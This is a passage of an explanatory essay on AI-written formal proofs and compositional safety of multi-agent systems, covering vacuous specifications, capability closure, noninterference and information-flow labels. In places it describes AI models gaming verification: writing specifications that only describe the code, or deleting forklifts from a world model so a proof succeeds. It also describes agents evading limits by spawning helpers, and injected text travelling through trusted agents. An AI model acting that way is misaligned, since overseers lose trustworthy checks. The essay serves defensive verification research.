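In October, Anthropic and the company Theorem went much further, using Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the researchers started from existing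 *fuzz tests*, which feed a program random inputs to see whether it crashes. They turned each test into a specification requiring that the program not fail on any input up to 64 MB. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the random tests had missed.

A binary of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 lines per instruction. By the traditional measure, the ratio of proof to code, this looks worse than seL4, but no person had to write those lines. microkerneldude's *benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025) had already criticised comparisons based on that ratio.

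Small teams can now attempt projects that once needed a laboratory. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes a JavaScript engine that translates programs into machine code as they run, with a proof of memory safety that extends to the generated code. Agents wrote everything under the guidance of one researcher, and the first version took about ten working days. Hickey (2026) reports in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* that a chain of verified parts, from an application down to a processor, took five weeks.

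These are successes that their developers chose to publish, so they don't give a success rate. *Vero* (2026) tested agents on 43 tasks based on whole software projects. On the harder ones, agents often failed to keep code and proof consistent, and their changes broke existing proofs or other parts of the project. Good component boundaries should help because they let an agent change one component without touching the proofs of neighbouring ones.

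AI also makes it easier to find contracts between components. In the xv6 project, agents could change specifications as well as proofs, and people did not have to trust most of those specifications. If an agent writes a contract that is too weak or too strong, the checker rejects one of the proofs. The proofs don't test the outermost specification or the hardware model this way, so people still have to read those.

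### Protecting the checker

Agents that are good at finding proofs are also good at finding bugs in proof checkers. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents found vulnerabilities in Lean's kernel and that Lean's developers published two post-mortems in August 2026. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and users can check a proof with all of them.

Claude wrote one of the new kernels, con-leche, under close human supervision. It also proved that con-leche never accepts a contradiction, provided the set theory behind the proof is consistent. A compiler bug could still undermine this result, so Lean's developers used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler, and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. Stronger protection doesn't have to make checking slow, since con-leche checks Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical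 library, in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA, a British research funding agency, has a programme to build tools for proofs on an even larger scale. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. David Dalrymple, the lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, designed the programme and is now its technical adviser. The original 2024 plan was to train specialised AI, demonstrate it with mathematical guarantees in safety-critical fields, and build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions.

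The revised plan of May 2026 has different priorities. Ammann, who wrote the plan, gives two reasons in *Safeguarded AI*: general-purpose models improved faster than ARIA expected, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for training models into tooling. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he would probably have funded none of the teams applying to train models, because he expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive anyway. The VeriContest result supports that expectation, at least for writing proofs.

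The theoretical aim of ARIA's programme is a single mathematical foundation in which people and AI agents can express and combine different kinds of models, including neural networks. Engineers describe a power line with differential equations, equipment failures with probabilities and control software with discrete states. To prove something about the whole grid, they need to connect these descriptions without changing what any of them means. The foundation should also distinguish known probabilities from unknown ones. A specification might then limit the chance of harm compared with doing nothing.

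The planned infrastructure would replace text files with a database of programs, specifications and proofs. The database would accept a theorem only with a valid proof. After a change, it would check the new material without rechecking everything, much as Ding and Shang do with their dependency graph. Many agents would work in parallel on their own copies. If two changes conflicted, the system would report which constraint they violated, whereas current tools show only which lines of text differ.

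ARIA also wants the database to store *certificates*, compact mathematical objects that are hard to find but much easier to check. The classic example is a Lyapunov function V, which proves that a system settles at a target state. If f(x) is the state that follows x, and the target is 0, then V must be zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and satisfy

V(f(x)) < V(x) for every x ≠ 0.

If a system halves its distance x from the target at each step, V(x) = x² is a Lyapunov function, because each step reduces V to a quarter of its previous value. For a power grid controlled by a neural network, engineers may be unable to write V by hand, but they could train another network to represent it. A checker then only needs to verify that V meets the required conditions, however long the training took.

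These are aims, and the revised plan includes no measurements of the tools. The tooling work was fully funded by May 2026, and the programme runs until the end of 2027. The completed work ARIA describes is more modest. One team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. ARIA has dropped its planned second round of demonstrations in physical systems and now gives priority to cybersecurity. Its latest call for proposals sought teams to build verified security software and others to attack it.

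### The pipeline behind the PocketFlow proof

Moon and Varshney provide a small working example of AI writing a model, a specification and a proof. Their pipeline produced the proof that the PocketFlow framework blocks forbidden actions, and it has seven phases:

1. AI models explore the code and map the paths an action can take through it.
2. They write a contract for the interface, including the types of its inputs and outputs.
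3. For each path, they write the safety property, an abstract model and the material for the refinement proof.
4. Three gates test the specification.
5. Dafny tries to verify it.
6. If Dafny fails, an AI model decides whether the cause is a missing hint, a modelling error or a claim it can't prove.
7. An AI model repairs the proof file, and the process returns to the gates.

In the third phase, the step that writes the safety property receives only the interface contract and a trusted template, not the implementation. If the AI could see the code at this step, it might write a property that just describes what the code does. For example, if the programmer had forgotten to restrict file access, the property might become "the agent may read any file", and the proof would succeed. A later step sees the code to build the model, but it can't weaken the property.

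The gates look for specifications that Dafny would accept for the wrong reasons:

- The *resolution* gate requires the specification to pass Dafny's syntax and type checks within 30 seconds.
- The *vacuity* gate removes almost everything from the invariant and empties the proofs of the lemmas. Verification must now fail. If it succeeds, the specification demanded almost nothing.
- The *discrimination* gate has an AI model insert a plausible mistake into the proof file. Verification must fail again.

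Moon and Varshney tried the pipeline on two workflows, an agent that reads files and one that retrieves documents before answering. They made four runs to compare results with and without the barrier. Every path passed all three gates and the final verification. Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path, and each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens. Runs without the barrier used 25 to 56 per cent more tokens because the AI also read the code before writing the property.

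### A property about an empty field

Despite these results, one of the specifications was useless. The trusted template had fields for the effects of the file-reading agent, such as a record of the files it had read, but none for the effects of the document-retrieval workflow. With the barrier in place, the AI substituted an existing field, and the property still restricted the agent. Without the barrier, the AI noticed the mismatch and left the field empty.

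Suppose the property is "every path in the record lies in the permitted folder". If nothing ever writes to the record, the property is *vacuously true*, whatever the agent reads. Dafny correctly accepted it, but it gave no protection.

All three gates passed because they test the invariant that links the abstract model to the implementation. They don't test whether each safety property refers to anything that can happen. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that every relevant field can be non-empty in some reachable state. This would catch an empty record, but not one that omits only some of the files the agent reads.

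### Verified programs that do the wrong thing

Weak specifications are common in other AI-written proofs. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced a published method for generating verified programs with Claude Opus 4.7. It counted how many accepted programs had a *postcondition*, a statement of what must be true when the program finishes, and how many of these referred to a separately defined specification.

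| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted programs with a postcondition that refers to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

For about nine in ten accepted programs, Dafny therefore proved basic properties such as termination but nothing about the answer. Most of the programs were still correct, with 92.6 per cent of those for HumanEval passing its basic tests. The last row also undercounts useful proofs, because a postcondition can be meaningful without referring to a separate specification.

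A postcondition that refers to the specification can still be too weak to ensure that a program is correct. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. Its postcondition refers to a definition called MaxCorrect, but MaxCorrect requires only that the result is not negative, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes verification. In their pipeline, every verified component must have at least one postcondition that refers to the specification, yet 11 to 15 per cent of the fully verified programs failed hidden tests. Errors in translation or in the tests may explain some of these failures.

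A specification can also be right but incomplete. In *AxDafny* (2026), an AI system verified 52 of 100 programming tasks of medium difficulty. Only six of the 52 programs passed the original tests, while 44 ran out of time and two ran out of memory. A proof that a program's answer is correct doesn't limit the time or memory the program uses.

Mathematicians have a similar problem with AI-written proofs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that Lean code is an important signal, but readers need to run some tests first if an AI wrote it. OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers also shows the value of formal proof. The company has retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and all three were among those without Lean code.

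### The gap between the model and the world

A proof checker can only compare formal texts, so it can't tell whether a world model matches the warehouse it describes, or whether a specification matches what the warehouse's owner wants. The main objection to AI-written proofs is that they move errors into the model and the specification, where no checker can find them. Ammann accepts the premise, writing that "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

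The strongest form of the objection is that AI makes such errors more likely. When a proof took months, the people writing it had to think hard about the specification and often noticed errors in it. An AI prover removes this unplanned review. It also produces verified software faster than anyone can read the specifications. If the same AI writes the model, the specification and the proof, a single misunderstanding can affect all three, and the proof will then show only that the model meets a mistaken specification.

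Automatic search may even favour bad models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that a language model write a world model as a program, let a model checker test it, and revise it after each failure. Successful verification could also serve as a reward in training. Suppose the world model of a warehouse includes forklifts, and the checker finds a possible collision. The language model can change the robot's route or delete the forklifts from the world model. Either change makes the verification succeed, but deleting the forklifts doesn't make the robot safer.

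There is good evidence for this objection when it comes to specifications. The empty field and the nearly trivial postconditions are the errors it predicts. There is less evidence about world models, because nearly all large proofs so far concern software, whose environment is comparatively easy to describe.

### How far the remedies go

One remedy is to make the world model cautious. Delgrange describes methods that retain all the models that fit the data and accept a change in a robot's behaviour only if every one of them predicts an improvement. In the paper's example, a delivery robot trained in the main corridor discovers a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but only because the robot has never encountered the forklifts that use it. A cautious verifier would mark the route as uncertified until the robot had more data. Current methods of this kind need a lot of data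 and don't scale to large environments. Delgrange's paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments.

People can also concentrate on the parts that a checker can't assess. In Hickey's project, people focused on the statements and designs, and nobody reviewed the proofs. ARIA wants tools that help with such reviews by pointing out edge cases and hidden assumptions. Running a specification on examples can also reveal mistakes. Before proving anything, Serbanuta and colleagues had to translate the VeriContest specifications into another form, and they tested whether each translation accepted correct answers and rejected altered ones. This worked for 658 of the 1,007 specifications. For the rest, they relied largely on reviews by an AI agent, which found no errors. Experts had already reviewed the original specifications, an advantage that a new project would not have.

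Runtime checks can detect a wrong model after deployment. Ammann proposes comparing incoming observations with the mathematical model and reporting anything that doesn't fit. A forklift in the shortcut would trigger a warning. Like any runtime monitor, this check needs a safe fallback and sensors that detect the danger in time.

The most reliable remedy at present is to choose a narrow domain. "The program does not crash" is a short requirement that nearly everyone shares. A processor also has a published description of what each instruction does, while a warehouse does not. In one case, Anthropic's researchers could take the specification from the public standard for the zlib compression format. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the no-crash proofs cover only particular entry points in a modelled RISC-V and Linux environment.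 Most laptops use other processors, so the proofs don't cover code compiled for them.

In an AI system, the payment queue, the runtime monitor and the framework around the language model are conventional software of this kind. An AI prover could verify them against short rules, such as the one about refunds over 200 euros. No public standard defines a justified refund, so the shop would have to write that specification itself.

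## When safe parts make an unsafe whole

An AI prover could verify the shop's payment queue, monitor and agent framework one at a time, and the assembled system could still do something the shop forbids. Suppose one agent can read customers' private files but can't contact anyone outside the shop, and another can email outsiders but can't open the files. Neither can leak a customer's data alone, but they can leak it together if the first can message the second.

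### Computing what agents can do together

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, reduces this problem to its smallest case. One agent has capability u₁ and another has u₂. Any group with both also gains f, which is forbidden. In general, a rule (S, T) means that a group with every capability in S also gains those in T. The *closure* cl(A) contains everything a group can reach from a starting set A, and a program computes it as follows:

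1. Start with C = A.
2. Find every rule whose preconditions S all lie in C, and add its results T to C.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

In the smallest case, this gives

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, cl({u₂}) = {u₂} and cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}.

A set of capabilities is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. Each agent is therefore safe on its own, but the pair is not. This can't happen if every rule has a single precondition, because each capability the pair reached would then follow from one that an agent already had.

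Spera's longer example is a travel assistant with 12 capabilities. It starts with two of them, reading the customer's request and retrieving the customer's profile.

| Round | New capabilities | What enables them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flight search, hotel search, visa check | The request |
| 2 | Price comparison | The profile and both searches |
| 3 | Flight booking | Price comparison and visa check |
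| 3 | Hotel booking | Price comparison |
| 4 | Itinerary | Both bookings |
| 4 | Insurance | Flight booking |
| 4 | Local activities | Hotel booking |
| 5 | Discounted package | Both bookings and insurance |

If one agent could only read requests and another could only retrieve profiles, the first would reach four capabilities and the second would reach one, but together they would reach all 12. A company that forbade automatic flight bookings would approve both agents if it checked them separately, even though together they could book flights. Checking every pair of agents would still miss a forbidden capability that requires three others, each held by a different agent.

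Spera examined 900 tool-use trajectories from two public benchmarks, ToolBench and TaskBench, and found at least one joint dependency in 42.6 per cent of them (95 per cent confidence interval, 39.4 to 45.8 per cent). For ToolBench, a program inferred the dependencies by looking for steps that the earlier tools enabled together but that no chain of single preconditions could explain. Two people also labelled a tenth of the ToolBench trajectories by hand and largely agreed with each other, but their agreement does not measure the program's accuracy. For TaskBench, Spera used the dependency graphs supplied with the data.

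The result shows how often tools depend on each other, not how often a combination is dangerous. Spera lists replication on two more benchmarks as pending. He works at the company Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the paper's methods, so replication by outsiders would be especially valuable.

### What the theorem rules out

Spera concludes that an architecture relying only on guarantees about components is "structurally incomplete, regardless of how carefully those components are designed". This is true if the guarantees describe only what each component can do alone, but not if they are component contracts, because engineers must also prove that the contracts together imply the requirement on the whole system.

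In the shop, the finding that the first agent can't leak data depends on the assumption that nobody else will send its messages outside. The second agent violates this assumption, so the check of the connection fails and the engineers discover the problem. They could then require the first agent to pass on only order numbers and amounts, and the second to email only what it receives. Together, these guarantees rule out the leak, although the pair still has both capabilities. A closure computation would still reject the pair, because it doesn't account for guarantees about how the agents use their capabilities.

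Spera argues that contracts address a different problem. They verify a fixed combination against a property stated in advance, whereas the closure covers everything that a growing set of capabilities could reach. This is a real advantage for agents that acquire new tools during a run. But the closure is itself a compositional method, since

cl(A ∪ B) = cl(cl(A) ∪ cl(B)).

Engineers can compute each agent's closure once and combine the results. Only the "safe" verdicts can't be combined, because they omit the list of capabilities that the joint check needs.

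### The cost of a joint check

For n capabilities and m rules that have at most k preconditions each, computing a closure takes time proportional to n + mk. For 1,000 capabilities and 10,000 rules with five preconditions each, this is roughly 51,000 basic steps, so a company could repeat the check whenever an agent joins a group. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) proves that the closure is equivalent to a simple program in Datalog, a rule language for databases, so existing Datalog methods can update only the affected results when capabilities change.

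Writing the rules takes the most work. If nobody records that reading files and sending email together enable a leak, the program won't detect the leak. In the model, agents also never lose a capability, so it can't represent a budget that runs down.

Two of the first paper's other theorems are wrong as stated. According to one, the gain in reachable capabilities is *submodular*, meaning that a capability never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. But in the smallest case, adding u₂ to an empty set gains only u₂, while adding it to a set that contains u₁ gains both u₂ and f. The theorem holds if every rule has a single precondition, but that excludes the joint dependencies the paper is about. Without that restriction, the theorem needs a different definition of gain.

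Spera uses submodularity to guarantee that a *greedy* method, which always adds the capability with the largest immediate gain, achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible total. This guarantee also fails. Suppose an agent may acquire two capabilities. Two of the options each unlock one extra capability, while two others unlock nothing on their own but unlock 100 extra capabilities together. The greedy method picks the first two and gains four capabilities in total, while the best choice gains 102.

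The other theorem concerns minimal unsafe sets, which become safe if any one capability is removed. Checking whether a set of b capabilities is minimal unsafe takes only b + 1 closure computations, one for the whole set and one for each capability left out. The theorem mistakenly classes this check as coNP-complete, which would probably make it infeasible in large cases. Listing *all* minimal unsafe sets can still be infeasible. If a forbidden result requires 20 steps and two different tools can perform each step, there are more than a million such sets. Neither mistake affects the smallest case or the closure algorithm.

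### Secrets that leak through a connection

Suppose the payment queue never sends more than 200 euros without approval, whatever messages it receives. Connecting it to other components can only remove behaviours, so the rule still holds. The same is true of any property of individual traces that a component guarantees in every environment.

Some security requirements can't be checked one trace at a time. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) studies requirements on a system's whole set of traces, which it calls *hyperproperties*. One example is a limit on the average response time over all runs, which a single slow run doesn't violate. Another is noninterference, which, in the versions discussed here, requires every public observation to be compatible with different secrets. These versions consider only which secrets are possible, not how probable each one is.

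Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a program that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing unpredictably. Someone who sees a 1 can't tell what the secret is, because the program could have output 1 whether the secret was 0 or 1. A version that always outputs the secret bit refines this program, because it does nothing the original couldn't do, but it reveals the secret. Refinement preserves every property of individual traces, but it can destroy secrecy by removing the other traces that could explain what an observer sees.

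Connecting components also removes traces. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) studies the effect on secrecy, and *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) analyses one of McCullough's examples. In a simplified version, two components process secret tasks and pass on each finished task. A member of the public can send them the command "cancel". A component with no task in progress may then reply "nothing to cancel" or stay silent. The reply from one component doesn't reveal whether there have been any secret tasks, because they may all be finished.

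When the components are connected in a loop, each finished task goes straight to the other component. Once a secret task enters the loop, one of the components is always working on it. If both reply "nothing to cancel", the public knows that no secret task has entered. McLean supposes that an idle component gives this reply half the time. Both then give it in 25 per cent of attempts if there is no secret task, and never if there is one. Malicious software on the secret side could therefore send messages to the public by adding or withholding tasks.

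McLean traces the problem to feedback, where each component's output affects the other's input. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that noninterference still holds when components are composed without feedback, and found a way to connect components that preserves noninterference even with feedback.

### Stronger secrecy properties

Designers who need feedback can instead require a property that still holds under feedback. *A General Theory of Security Properties* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1997) defines one, the perfect security property, and proves that it composes. The table compares it with three properties that McLean studied.

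| Property | What it requires | Survives one-way connection? | Survives feedback? | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised noninterference | Any possible secret inputs fit with any possible public activity | Yes | Not always | Loops need separate analysis |
| Noninference | Deleting all secret events leaves a possible trace | Yes | Yes | Forbids secret outputs that occur without secret inputs |
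| Separability | Any possible secret activity fits with any possible public activity | Yes | Yes | Public events may not affect secret ones |
| Perfect security property | A secret event that could happen next can do so without changing the later public events | Yes | Yes | The theory assumes components accept every input at any time |

Some of these properties rule out harmless systems. For example, separability forbids a secret log of public events, even though the public learns nothing from it. The perfect security property permits such a log.

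The problem also affects many current tools, which enforce a weaker form of noninterference that lets a secret influence whether a program makes progress. *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* proves that two components can each satisfy this condition and still leak a secret when they run side by side and each regularly gets a turn. Suppose one component gets stuck if a customer's account is secretly under investigation, and otherwise sends a public signal. The weaker condition permits this. A second component, using only public information, repeatedly reports whether the signal has arrived. Together they reveal the investigation, because the second component keeps reporting publicly that the signal has not arrived.

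Rafnsson and Sabelfeld show that a stricter condition, which also forbids leaks through whether a program makes progress, composes well. The noninterference proof by Garby and colleagues has a similar exception for leaks through whether a program finishes, so applying it to several agents running together would need a further argument.

Another solution is to make everything the public sees depend only on public inputs. Removing traces can't break this requirement, so refinement preserves it. Engineers can verify it by running two copies of the system with the same public inputs but different secrets, and checking that their public outputs match. This turns the requirement into an ordinary safety property of the pair, but two copies of a million-state system can have up to a trillion joint states to check. *Hypercontracts* (2021) extends component contracts to information flow, so engineers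 can derive what two components guarantee about secrets when connected.

### Interference through shared resources

Agents can also interfere with each other without exchanging messages. Suppose the shop has 300 euros left in its daily refund budget. Two agents check the balance at the same moment, and each sends a refund of 250 euros. The shop has now paid 500 euros. Each agent's program would be correct if it ran alone, because nothing else could change the balance between the check and the payment.

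The shop could have one ledger check the balance and deduct the refund in a single step that no other agent can interrupt. Agents would then have to wait for each other, and a fault in the ledger would stop all refunds. The shop could instead give each agent its own budget of 150 euros. This avoids waiting, but neither agent could send a refund of 250 euros, even if the shop still had enough money.

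Separate resources also make proofs easier to reuse, including proofs about capability modules. Two such modules combine safely only if neither causes effects that the other doesn't allow. Separate resources can also close hidden channels. If a secret task slows down a shared computer, an agent on the public side may notice the delay. Separate computers prevent this, but some will stand idle while others are overloaded.

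Researchers have studied this kind of interference much less than attacks that spread through messages. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 197 works on the security of systems with several language-model agents and found little direct evidence about shared resources. Its main example is an attack in which blocking behaviour spreads from one agent to the next until the service becomes unavailable.

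They also propose testing whether a failure comes from the interaction by removing the connection between the agents and repeating the experiment. If the failure is unchanged, it was already present in one agent. If it becomes rarer or less severe, the connection was amplifying it, and if it disappears, the combination was causing it. The test doesn't work for failures such as collusion, which have no meaning without a relationship between agents.

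### Messages that mislead

An agent can also cause harm by giving another agent wrong or incomplete information. Suppose a customer writes, "Your manager has already approved my refund." The agent that reads the letter summarises it as "refund approved by manager" and sends this to the payment agent, which relies on the summary and pays. The mistake in the summary is small, and it is usually reasonable to act on another agent's report. The harm occurs because the summary leaves out that the claim came from the customer. Yang and colleagues describe the same pattern in attacks where outside text passes through several trusted agents until it reaches one that can send email or run code.

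The architectural response is information-flow control, which labels statements and keeps the labels attached when agents summarise or forward them. The payment agent could then reject any approval that did not come from the approval log. *SPA* explains that *confidentiality* labels restrict where information may go, and *integrity* labels restrict which actions it may influence. The two-channel design by Peters-Gill and colleagues applies the same idea to messages between agents.

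Tracking where a statement came from does not establish that it is true. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a common assumption behind these designs, that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy and only the data may be hostile. A faulty tool could therefore attach the wrong label. Individually truthful reports can also lead a group of agents to a false belief, as in research that Yang and colleagues cite. For example, an agent might accurately report three good reviews of a supplier and leave out twenty bad ones.

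A second agent can guard against this only if it has access to the original reviews and checks them independently. This duplicates work, and it achieves little if both agents use the same model and make correlated mistakes.

### What tracking origins costs

Labels become more restrictive as agents combine information, which security researchers call *label creep*. In an example from *Flowsh* (2026), users A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another. Only B and C may read a text based on both. If an agent adds a third document that only D may read, nobody may read the result.

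Language models make the problem worse because they mix everything in their context, so a cautious system has to assume that any input may have affected any output. How to choose which parts of the context to label separately is an open challenge, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026).

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated label creep in groups of agents. Once an agent in the simulation encounters sensitive data, it keeps the label permanently and passes it on with every message about the task. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced sensitive data or took place after the agent had encountered some. They compared each layout with an ideal one, where agents had direct links wherever the task required them.

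With five agents and tasks of 20 tool calls, four of them sensitive, the share was above the ideal by about 5 percentage points when all messages went through a central coordinator, 4 points when they went through a hierarchy of managers, and 3 points when the agents formed a ring. An agent that relays a message acquires its label, and a central coordinator relays every message. A fully connected group matched the ideal because its messages never pass through an agent that doesn't need them.

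But direct links take a lot of work to monitor, since 5 fully connected agents have 10 links and 20 have 190. Using more agents reduced label creep because each agent's separate memory holds only some of the sensitive data. Gregory and colleagues suggest linking only some pairs of agents as a compromise. With five agents, a random network with 7 of the 10 possible links spread labels less than a ring, which has 5, and approached the performance of a fully connected group.

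Labels also spread less if only a few dedicated agents could use the sensitive tools. In the shop, for example, one agent might handle all banking data. Even the ideal layout did not prevent label creep, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need *declassification*, a controlled way to remove labels. Every declassification rule becomes part of the trusted base, because a mistake in it can release a secret. The simulation used no language models, and the researchers counted links and labelled calls as stand-ins for real costs and lost work.

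Restrictions can also be more selective. CaMeL's quarantined model has no tools, but the Elba system by Zhou and colleagues lets a helper that has read untrusted data keep using the tools its labels permit.

### Limits on who may combine capabilities

To prevent the leak in the opening example, the shop must ensure that no path connects agents that read private files with agents that email outsiders, or put a check on every path between them, such as a gateway that lets through only order numbers and amounts. Giving the two capabilities to different agents is not enough, since the agents could still work together. The shop should run the closure computation on each group of agents that can reach one another without passing through such a check.

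These limits also prevent useful combinations. If the travel company never let the agent with the customer's request work with the agent that has the profile, the assistant would lose seven of its 12 capabilities, including both bookings. A gateway preserves more capabilities, but engineers must specify what may pass through it and verify that it blocks everything else.

The limits must also hold as the system changes. An agent could bypass them by starting a helper with access to email, or by leaving a file in a folder that an agent in another group can read. The shop must therefore repeat the joint check before it adds an agent, gives an agent a new tool or opens a new connection, and it must prevent its agents from making these changes themselves.
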